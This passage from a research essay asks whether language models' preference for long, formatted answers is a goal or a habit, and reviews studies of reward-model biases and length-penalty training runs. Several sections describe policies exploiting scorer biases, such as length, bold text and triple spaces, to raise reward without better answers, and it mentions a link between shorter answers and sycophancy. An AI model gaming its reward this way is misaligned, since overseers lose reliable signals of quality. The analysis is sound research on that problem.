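A version of the score for substitution could use as its baseline the number of words the model writes in the file when its answers have no length limit. Suppose it writes 100 words in the file without the limit, 1,000 with the limit, and 2,000 when asked to fill the file. The score is (1,000 − 100) / (2,000 − 100), or about 0.47. If the model wrote only out of a habit triggered by the file, it would write the same number of words with and without the limit, and the score would be zero.

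A low score wouldn't rule out that a model wants length for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic explicit goals, such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks, and most did not make full use of their abilities. The models often measured the blocks too few times, although they measured more carefully when measuring was the whole task.

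In a *choice* test, the experimenter shows the model two texts by other authors, equally good but of different lengths, and asks which one to publish. The model writes neither text, so a habit of writing long answers gives it no reason to pick either. A model that wants length for its own sake might show no preference if it wants to write at length itself, not for long texts to exist. A preference for the longer text could also come from a belief that length indicates quality, so it matters that the model chooses between the texts rather than grading them.

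One test is whether the model will give up something else to write a longer answer. The agent might earn ten points for a short answer and eight for a long one, and the experimenter can widen the gap until the model switches to short answers. This follows the usual definition of the stronger of two desires as the one a creature acts on when it can satisfy either but not both. Persistence at a single gap is weak evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that language models can get stuck repeating an output, so persistence doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. How length changes as the gap widens is more informative.

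| Test | Intrinsic end | Instrumental preference | Context-bound habit | General habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: new contexts | Long answers, unless a stronger aim competes | Long where the model expects length to win approval | Long only near the original cues | Long almost everywhere |
| Devaluation: approval loses its worth, cues stay | Continues | Shrinks or stops | Continues | Continues |
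| Substitution: usual route closed | Length moves to another route | Another route to approval, long or short | No new route | No new route |
| Choice: texts by others | Usually the longer one | The one it expects to win approval | No preference from the habit | No preference from the habit |
| Cost: length loses something else | Pays up to some price | Pays while the expected approval is worth more | Largely ignores the price | Largely ignores the price |

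These predictions are for pure cases, and even people's preferences can be less orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose between two bets, each worth about $4 on average. Many chose one bet but offered to pay more for the other. If changing how people are asked can reverse a preference about money, tests of what a model chooses and tests of what it will give up may disagree without either result being wrong.

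### Spread is weak evidence of an end

An assistant that uses headings in emails, recipes and condolence notes may like headings, but a general habit or a small change in the probability of starting one would produce the same behavior. In the table, an intrinsic end and a general habit differ only under substitution, choice and cost. Testing the model in more contexts can rule out a narrow cue, but it can't show that the model pursues anything.

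A model could want length for its own sake even if it writes at length only in some contexts. People have conditional desires, such as wanting a beer later if they aren't too tired. A model might likewise value long proofs for themselves and have no interest in long emails. It might also value length everywhere but nearly always put a stronger aim first, such as doing what the user asked.

### An instruction changes the cue as well as the value

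If a model complies when told to answer in one sentence, that doesn't show whether it cares about length, because all four readings can explain it. A model with an instrumental preference for length would write briefly because brevity now earns the user's approval. A model that values length as an intrinsic end might care more about following instructions. If the model has a context-bound habit of writing at length, the instruction might remove the cue for it. If the habit is general, a separate habit of obeying requests about length could override it. Disobedience is somewhat more informative because it counts against a preference for that user's approval, but it could still come from a habit, an intrinsic end or a failure to follow the instruction.

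The version of Schulz and Scheuber's test that tells the agent its outcome is worthless has the same problem, because the announcement is also new text in the prompt. Language models are trained on text about people who stop working for worthless rewards, and a model could stop because it is imitating that text. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. In the first, models from other developers predict the result from a description of the experiment. If they predict it correctly, the result can't distinguish a real change in motivation from a continuation of familiar text. The second uses a "told copy", the model before training with its training history described in the prompt. If the told copy behaves the same way, a description alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

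An experimenter can also try to change the cue and the value separately. To change mainly the cue, the prompt could mention that an earlier customer liked short replies, without asking for one. Changing the value alone is harder. The experimenter could train the model on documents stating that the scorer no longer considers length, then ask the original questions word for word. A second copy of the model, trained on similar documents about an unrelated change, would control for the effect of the extra training. If only the first copy's answers get shorter, the model was probably writing long answers partly to get the scorer's approval.

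## What preference data and reward models favour

The scope and devaluation tests both depend on knowing what training rewarded. A scorer is easier to examine than a policy, because an experimenter can give it any text, change one feature and compare the scores. Researchers have done this for length, bold text, lists, emojis, hedging and spacing. Some early results do not hold for newer scorers.

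### Early measurements

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on a public dataset of human choices between answers, then used it to score 4,000 answers from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Longer answers scored markedly higher, but they may also have been more helpful, so this doesn't show that length itself raised the score. Shen and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a large and a small scorer to predict people's choices jointly. The large one received the answers intact, while the small one received them with random noise that blurred their meaning and left little to learn from except simple features such as length. The small scorer could therefore account for the effect of length on people's choices. Shen and colleagues then discarded it and kept the large one, whose scores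 varied much less with length.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, examined 700,000 preference pairs that developers had used to train several strong open reward models. The chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. They trained an ordinary reward model on these pairs and used it to pick the best of 64 drafts for each prompt. Its picks averaged 2,992 characters. They trained a second reward model with extra pairs that included answers to other prompts. In these pairs, an on-topic answer was always labelled better than an off-topic one, whatever their lengths, and two off-topic answers were labelled a tie. The second model's picks averaged 1,770 characters.

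Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the question to format by comparing preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. One contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Another comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The first figure in each table cell is for preferred answers and the second is for rejected ones.

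| Who chose | Average words | With exclamation marks | With links | With an affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, Chatbot Arena | 192 / 160 | 18.5% / 15.8% | 1.2% / 1.1% | 7.3% / 6.5% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval | 325 / 239 | 23.3% / 21.8% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 10.1% / 9.1% |
| GPT-4, UltraFeedback | 198 / 175 | 22.5% / 24.0% | 3.2% / 2.3% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour long answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, usually more strongly in GPT-4's case, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. On AlpacaEval, 2.0% of the answers GPT-4 preferred contained emojis, against 1.4% of those it rejected. GPT-4's preferred answers on AlpacaEval were also 36% longer than the rejected ones, while users' preferred answers were 20% longer. For exclamation marks, however, the gap was wider among users.

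These proportions can't isolate the effect of format, since better models may use more formatting. The way people or models choose between answers may matter too. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The gap in length was smaller there, and the gaps for exclamation marks and affirmative tone reversed.

For each of several format and style features, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers with the feature, removed it and had several scorers compare the two versions. A scorer unaffected by the feature would favour the original about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it 90% of the time for bold text and 76% for lists, with emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative tone in between. A reward model called ArmoRM favoured bold text 98% of the time but links only 27%. Another, OffsetBias, had extra training to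 reduce its biases, but its preference for lists rose from 69% to 84%. Some of these preferences may reflect readability, because an answer written as a list can become awkward without its markers.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answers differed only in that the preferred one had a list. The model favoured lists 71.5% of the time when these made up about one pair in 700, and 77.5% when they made up about one in 140.

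### Newer scorers can mark length down

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, averaging 477 words, without changing its final answer. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution and both versions of the correct one. If verbosity had no effect, the concise and verbose versions would outscore the incorrect solution equally often.

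| Reward model | Correct solution wins when concise | Correct solution wins when verbose | Correlation of score with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The 2023 DeBERTa scorer did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects length rather than mathematics, and it would presumably do very badly if the incorrect solution were the long one. The four newer scorers did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data, though they did not test the explanation by varying the data. Part of the penalty may also be justified, since 300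 extra words from a small model could contain mistakes or repetition.

The last column of the table seems to contradict this result, because all five scorers still gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat. But the longer answers there may have been better, whereas on GSM8K the final answer stayed the same. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for long answers and attract high scores. Training depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, the correlation within a prompt had an average size of only 0.10 across the five scorers.

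Length bias can favour longer or shorter responses, depending on the scorer and the comparison, so a model's verbosity doesn't show that its scorer favoured length.

Fein and colleagues also edited the scorers' internal activations. They averaged a scorer's activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction for verbosity, and subtracted that direction from the activations before the final score was computed. The DeBERTa scorer's rate for verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, and the AllenAI scorer's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The rates for concise solutions changed by less than four points. Much of the length effect in these two scorers therefore comes from a single direction in their activations. The Skywork-Llama scorer's rate for verbose solutions rose by only two points, so its bias may be more complicated.

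Training data can change the size of the bias even when scorers start from the same model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one scorer on choices about English conversations and another on choices about conversations in 13 other languages. On a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one, each scorer picked the better answer about 85% of the time when both were concise. When the worse answer was verbose, the English scorer's rate fell to 59.8% and the multilingual scorer's to 78.3%. Adding headings, bold text and lists to the worse answer lowered these rates by a further 4.9 and 1.6 points. The two groups of annotators worked for different companies, so language may not explain the difference.

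Instructions to annotators may also matter. A third reward model was trained only on programming preferences, from annotators who had been told to consider comments and coding style. It ranked 94% of pairs correctly when length and formatting favoured the better answer, but only 52% when they favoured the worse one.

The preference for hedging may also have reversed. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT's labelers favoured hedged answers, but when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, these beat wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. All five scorers also responded to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this by comparing how probable a text was under one language model with how probable it was under a panel of others, since a text that is unusually probable under one model is likely to resemble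 that model's own writing. The correlations between this measure and the score averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, with some positive and others negative.

### A search for biases nobody had listed

All these tests cover features that somebody thought to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for biases. A language model examines answers with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then rewrite answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The program looks for features that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generates variations of the most promising features and repeats the process.

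They ran the search on Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the scorers that Fein and colleagues tested. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of 20 topics, and 10 of these biases passed a significance test on new prompts for both the scorer and the judge. Several candidates would make an answer longer, such as a "Notes" section in code documentation or explanations in brackets after technical terms.

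Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy were most surprised by a reward model's apparent preference for triple spaces between words, which they found using questions about political opinions. Their search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and moved to repeated words, which lowered it further. Extra spaces between words then raised the score by 0.91 in one batch of prompts. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41 in another, although the judge favoured the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared on many conversational topics but not all. Labelers seem unlikely to have chosen answers for their triple spaces, so this looks like an accident of how the reward model extrapolates to text unlike its training data.

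### When a longer answer deserves its score

The same researchers tested seven format features on a broad mix of 512 prompts, and only bold text raised the Skywork reward model's scores. When users asked for a how-to guide, lists raised them too. The preference for lists may be legitimate, because numbered steps help someone following instructions. A preference for length may also be legitimate, since a longer answer may contain information the reader needs.

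Preference data may not distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. Liu and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. If length and quality always rose and fell together, a scorer that rewarded only length could predict the same choices as one that rewarded only quality. In real data they sometimes diverge, and only pairs in which they do, such as a long, poor answer against a short, good one, can distinguish the two scorers.

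Evaluators face the same problem when they rank finished models. Dubois and colleagues dealt with it in 2024 with a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choices with length as one of its variables, and the corrected result keeps only what length can't explain. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = quality term + b × (difference in length)

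Suppose a model's quality contributes −0.2 to its log-odds of winning a comparison, and its longer answers contribute 0.6. The total is 0.4, so the model wins about 60% of comparisons. If its answers were the same length as its opponent's, the log-odds would be −0.2 and it would win about 45%.

Controlling for answer length can reverse the ranking of two policies. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with their ordinary reward model and another with ODIN, a reward model designed to separate quality from length. The first policy averaged 2,416 characters per answer and beat GPT-4's answers 41.1% of the time, while the ODIN policy averaged 1,559 characters and won 37.1%. With length control, the first policy's win rate was 33.5% and the ODIN policy's was 48.3%.

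Chatbot Arena's style controls add length and formatting features, such as headings, bold text and lists, to the regression that ranks models from users' votes.

A regression of this kind removes the legitimate part of a preference along with the bias. If users are right to want longer how-to guides, the correction still removes the credit a model earned for writing them. It also doesn't correct for features the regression omits, so a length-controlled score from GPT-4 may still be higher for answers with links. The corrected figure estimates how the judge would choose between answers of equal length, and the judge may be wrong about those too.

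Fein and colleagues avoided the problem by holding correctness fixed, which is possible in arithmetic because each question has a right answer. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended questions, where extra detail is also more likely to be useful.

### From a scorer's bias to a policy's behaviour

A scorer's bias may never reach the policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the text their search found may be very far from anything the policy would write. Suppose the starting model triple-spaces one answer in a million, triple spacing adds 0.4 to the score, and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the weight of those answers by exp(4), or about 55, but they still make up only about one in 18,000. If 30% of the starting model's answers have headings, the same bonus for headings would raise their share to about 96%.

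If a bias toward long answers to every question reaches the policy, the result could fit any of the four readings. Scorers whose bias depends on the question are more useful for telling the readings apart. The Skywork scorer, for example, favours lists in how-to guides but not across prompts in general. If a policy trained with it puts lists into condolence notes, the lists have probably spread beyond the questions on which they earned reward. That would suggest a habit with broad cues, or possibly a liking for lists. If the policy uses lists only in how-to guides, it may have a narrow habit, or it may expect lists to win approval only there.

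## Training experiments with learned reward models

Researchers measure how much of a reward model's bias passes to a language model by training the language model against that reward model and comparing its answers before and after. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for length in *A Long Way to Go*, and later work on length bias builds on their results.

### Three runs with PPO

Singhal and colleagues started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models already fine-tuned on example answers. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be helpful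 and another under an instruction such as to be unhelpful. The second answer is labeled worse without anyone comparing the two.

After PPO, the average answer length on held-out prompts rose for all three policies, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward also rose, and Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of that increase came from length.

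They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain within each band is zero, so length accounts for the whole rise.

Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD, but 53% on Stack. The starting model's answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so there was little to gain from writing more. Technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

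On WebGPT and Stack, few answers had the same length before and after training, so the comparison within length bands used little data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. In those runs, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

The method also counts any improvement that takes extra words as an effect of length. One of the paper's sample questions asks which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through the other options one by one. The correction needed only a few words, and the rest only made the answer longer. For a question that calls for an explanation, the improvement would be harder to separate from the added length.

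In the WebGPT run, training cut answers off at 156 tokens, but the test allowed 256, and the trained policy averaged 230. Most of its answers therefore continued past the length at which any text had earned a reward. Either of two dispositions would produce this result: a lower chance of stopping, which is the simplest kind of general habit, or a pursuit of length for its own sake.

### A reward for length alone

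Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

R* = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward depends only on length, so for WebGPT any 156-token answer earns 1, even if it is nonsense, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5.

A panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 held-out prompts. Each cell below gives the average length of a policy's answers in tokens and how often the panel preferred them.

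| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 230 / 58% | 257 / 58% | 94 / 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 / 56% | 252 / 59% | 98 / 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 / 53% | 248 / 58% | 163 / 51% |
| Longest of eight drafts from the starting model | 141 / 48% | 249 / 57% | 117 / 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models trained on preferences, and on WebGPT it did so with answers half as long. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned reward models hardly improve on a crude rule, and that such win rates are weak evidence of what a policy has learned.

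The obvious suspicion is that the panel simply likes long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge it may. The last row of the table is their check. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight drafts was longer than the length-trained policy's answers, yet the panel hardly preferred it to the starting model's ordinary answers, or preferred it less. So training on length must have changed something besides length. (On Stack every method produced about 250 tokens and a similar win rate, so that dataset can't help here.)

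Singhal and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the improvement in answers. The easiest way to fill 156 tokens is repetition, but the starting model rarely repeats itself, so the penalty discourages repetition and the trained model says more about the subject instead. The run without the penalty fits this explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD its answers were longer and its win rate fell back toward 50%, and on RLCD it overshot its 120-token target by more than 40 tokens.

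The explanation accounts for the third row of the table better than the fourth. The longest of eight drafts is also the starting model's own writing, so it shouldn't contain much repetition that the KL penalty would have prevented. The formula also reduces the reward for going past the target length, whereas picking the longest draft has no upper limit and will sometimes select a rambling one. Singhal and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters.

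### Why most fixes still left answers longer

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the PPO stage. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and dropped overlong answers from the updates. Reward did not rise during training with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, or with long answers dropped on Stack and RLCD. In all the other runs, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, though usually shorter than with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT they averaged 120 to 128 tokens, against 100 at the start and 230 with ordinary PPO. The reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO.

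All four changes leave the reward model as it was, and these reward models were strongly biased toward length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The scorers that Fein and colleagues tested later had a much weaker correlation. As long as longer answers score higher, a larger KL penalty can reduce the shift toward length but should not be expected to reverse it. Tripling the penalty cut the increase in length on WebGPT from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD the answers were slightly longer than with the ordinary penalty. The failed runs suggest that when the policy could not lengthen its answers, it had few other easy ways to raise its reward.

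Changing the preference data had more effect. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between length and score fell to −0.09. Training with the resulting reward model shortened the policy's answers from an average of 203 tokens to 148, and the panel preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

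Balancing did not work everywhere. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the balanced data no longer favoured length. Part of the reason may be how reward models learn from a small imbalance. Always picking the longer answer would have been right on only 56% of the original WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. But when Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's score margin through training, most margins stayed near zero, and the few large ones mostly favoured the longer answer, including in pairs where it was the wrong one. A small number of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore account for most of what the model learns.

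Scores from a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness were instead negatively correlated with length (about −0.3). PPO against this model did not lengthen answers, probably because a refusal is both harmless and short.

### DPO goes beyond its data

DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also lengthened answers in Singhal and colleagues' three settings. The largest increase was on WebGPT, from 100 tokens to 164.

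In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two datasets of human choices. In the first, made up of conversations with an assistant, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the second, made up of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still with a smaller β.

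DPO adjusts the probabilities of answers already in the dataset and samples no new ones during training. The policy therefore never generates a 150-token answer and gets a high reward for it, as it could under PPO. The extra length must come from how the network generalises from small differences within pairs, and a slightly lower chance of stopping at each point would be enough to produce it.

Park and colleagues instead trace the cause to the implicit reward, DPO's stand-in for a reward model's score. It depends on the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward acquires a length bias outside its training data, much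 as an explicit reward model can make errors on unfamiliar text.

Any policy that training has changed would show some of that relation, with or without a length bias. On average, a policy samples tokens to which it gives more probability than the starting model did, so each token tends to add a little to the logarithm. A 200-token answer has twice as many of these additions as a 100-token one. The growth in answer length is solid evidence because it is measured directly, but the 30 to 46% is a weaker sign of what the implicit reward favours.

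Park and colleagues' fix adds α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected one) inside the DPO loss. When the preferred answer is longer, the added margin makes the pair count as partly learned already, so the update is smaller; when it is shorter, the update is larger. Policies trained this way stayed much closer to the starting model's length. Some matched the length of ordinary DPO policies trained with a high β, and their win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, were higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

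In one training run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the conversation data, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the length term, answers barely grew, the win rate rose steadily over two passes, and the final policy beat the ordinary one with answers about half as long. Length seems to be the first thing these models learn from preferences, and a GPT-4 judge may rate answers as better just because they are longer.

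### A length penalty with a side effect

Lamparth and colleagues asked what happens to everything else when a developer suppresses length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO against the Skywork-Llama scorer and subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained twelve policies for 600 steps each, four with no penalty (λ = 0), four with λ = 4 and four with λ = 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The average confidence that the policies expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but it became less reliable at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a correct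 answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from about 72% to 65%.

Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary training against this reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias shifts optimisation to another feature that tends to occur with it.

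It is less clear why confidence rose. The scorer may give higher scores to confident wording, which could have become the next-best way to raise the score once length was penalised. Fein and colleagues' tests support this, since they showed that a hedging phrase makes a correct answer less likely to win. But confidence did not change in the runs without a penalty, which used the same scorer. A simpler explanation is that hedges add length. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, so a length penalty rewards the policy for leaving it out, however the scorer rates hedging. Lamparth and colleagues also note that penalising length discourages hedges. Brevity could also lower accuracy directly, if the model recalls facts better when it can write a sentence or two before committing to an answer. This would affect multiple-choice questions less. The runs do not distinguish between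 these explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the twelve GRPO policies.

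### Why a test set can't certify a fix

Developers usually check whether a corrected reward model's scores on a fixed collection of answers no longer depend on length but still rank good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the collection.

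Their proof leaves the features abstract, but an example with three shows how it works. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weights, though only quality matters, and the correction removes length. In the test collection, the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. The score no longer depends on length, and it depends on confidence and quality exactly as before.

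The next policies start from four models that differ only in how the features correlate in their answers. At the KL-regularised optimum, rewarding length also shifts every feature correlated with it, so removing that reward undoes those shifts. Average confidence and average quality each change by minus their correlation with length, divided by β. The results below use β = 1 and measure every feature in standard deviations.

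| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another feature moved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test collection are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from the collection is the same too. Only the starting model differs, and it is not used in the test. If the starting model's long answers tend to be its better ones, removing the reward for length makes the trained policy worse.

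The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. If the test collection comes from the starting model and β is known, the developer can also avoid the problem by reweighting those answers by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the best policy would do. This estimate is poor when the trained policy would favour answers that the starting model rarely writes, which is when problems are most likely. The reliable method is to train policies with and without the correction, then compare their quality and other features directly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these comparisons are enough to identify the outcome if the developer has listed the features that might change.

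Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reports enough to show that its correction worked without side effects. Five show a drop in quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods. Twelve others report a gain in quality on trained or selected answers but not what happened to the other features. The remaining thirteen don't measure the effect on a policy's quality, and none of the 30 measures the resulting policy's confidence. The five losses vary in seriousness, and the one that Park and colleagues describe, on the Reddit summaries, was slight and not statistically significant.

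The re-evaluation shows that a length correction can appear to work when answers to all prompts are pooled but fail among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training. One published method fits a curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it. Applied to five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in the pooled answers. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval question, however, the four newer reward models now scored longer answers lower, and three of them had a stronger relation to length than before. When Lamparth and colleagues used corrected scores to pick the best of several solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the models.

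### Where the search takes place

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes verbosity as the start of a strategy, saying that "the policy learns that optimizing observable artifacts is superior to executing the latent task." The training runs are compatible with that description, but they don't support it over a simpler one, in which the optimiser does the searching and changes the policy.

An update can make confident answers more probable without the policy representing the score or the scorer, as with a context-bound habit. Under DPO, the policy doesn't even produce answers to be scored during training.

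Each of Lamparth and colleagues' twelve policies trained under a single value of λ, so "substitution" here means a difference between separately trained policies. No policy first learned that longer answers were rewarded and then turned to confidence when that reward was removed. In the proof, the reward model's weight on confidence never changes, and the shift in confidence comes entirely from which features occur together in the starting model's answers. The definition covers movement in either direction, so the row that counts as bias substitution does so although confidence falls in it.

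When one bias shrinks and another grows, training has led to a different way of getting reward. This is evidence about the scorer and the starting model, but not about whether the trained model looks for such ways, because a policy that did would produce the same averages as one that didn't. Finding out would require the substitution test described earlier, which has little in common with reward bias substitution besides the name. None of these studies ran that test, changed what a policy could know about its scorer, or made it give up something else it had learned to obtain in order to gain length.

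These experiments also cover a narrow range of situations. Singhal and colleagues tested each of their three policies on held-out prompts from the dataset it had trained on. They could have tested scope by swapping the prompt sets, for instance by giving the WebGPT policy the conversations from RLCD. If its answers there were also twice their old length, the cue for long answers would have to be broader than the kind of question on which they earned reward. Lamparth and colleagues did go outside their training prompts, with TriviaQA and MMLU, and the loss of accuracy appeared there. But trivia questions are still questions put to an assistant, so these results give little evidence about whether the same policy would write differently when filling in a form or choosing between two texts by other people.

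All the policies in these experiments were small, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote out no reasoning before answering, so there was none to search for signs that they expected long answers to win approval.

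## Training experiments with explicit format and length rewards

When a developer writes a format or length term into the reward, the formula shows what is rewarded, but it is still unclear what the policy learns from the term. A response may have the right tags because of the format reward, because the model had already imitated tagged examples, because the prompt asks for tags, or because the task reward only counts answers that a program can find. Several experiments compare runs with and without such terms, and a few also change the prompt.

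### A tag reward, point by point

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained a model to locate items on a screen. The model receives a screenshot and a description of, say, a button. It has to reason inside one pair of tags and give coordinates inside another. They started with a strict, all-or-nothing format reward and then tried a more lenient one that adds up points:

| What the response contains | Points |
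|---|---|
| Tag that opens the reasoning | 1/2 |
| Tag that closes the reasoning | 1/2 |
| Tag that opens the answer | 1/3 |
| Tag that closes the answer | 1/3 |
| The right number of coordinates inside the answer tags | 1/3 |

Dividing the score by its maximum of 2 puts it between 0 and 1. A response that lacks only the closing reasoning tag scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, whereas the strict rule gives it 0. This reward can teach a model to use the tags, but it offers no incentive to reason at length, because the score doesn't depend on what the model writes between the reasoning tags.

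Partial credit should matter most early in training. Suppose GRPO samples six responses to a prompt, as Kang and colleagues did, and all six give the wrong location. None has the full format, but one contains the tag that opens the reasoning. Under the strict rule every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. Under the lenient rule that response gets 0.25 and the others get 0, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +2.24 and −0.45. A correct response would get the same +2.24 if all six had the same format and the other five were wrong, so one tag can count as much as solving the problem.

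The change made little difference. Accuracy after 500 training steps was 79.2% with the strict reward and 79.9% with the lenient one. Kang and colleagues had also loosened the task reward to accept coordinates in any style, so even this small gain can't be credited to the format reward alone. Accuracy rose further, to 83.4%, when the model had to name a point instead of drawing a box and earned the task reward whenever the point fell inside the target. In a later comparison, sampling eight responses per prompt instead of six lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. If an arbitrary setting can change accuracy that much, the 0.7-point gap between the strict and lenient rewards could easily be chance.

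### Runs with and without a format reward

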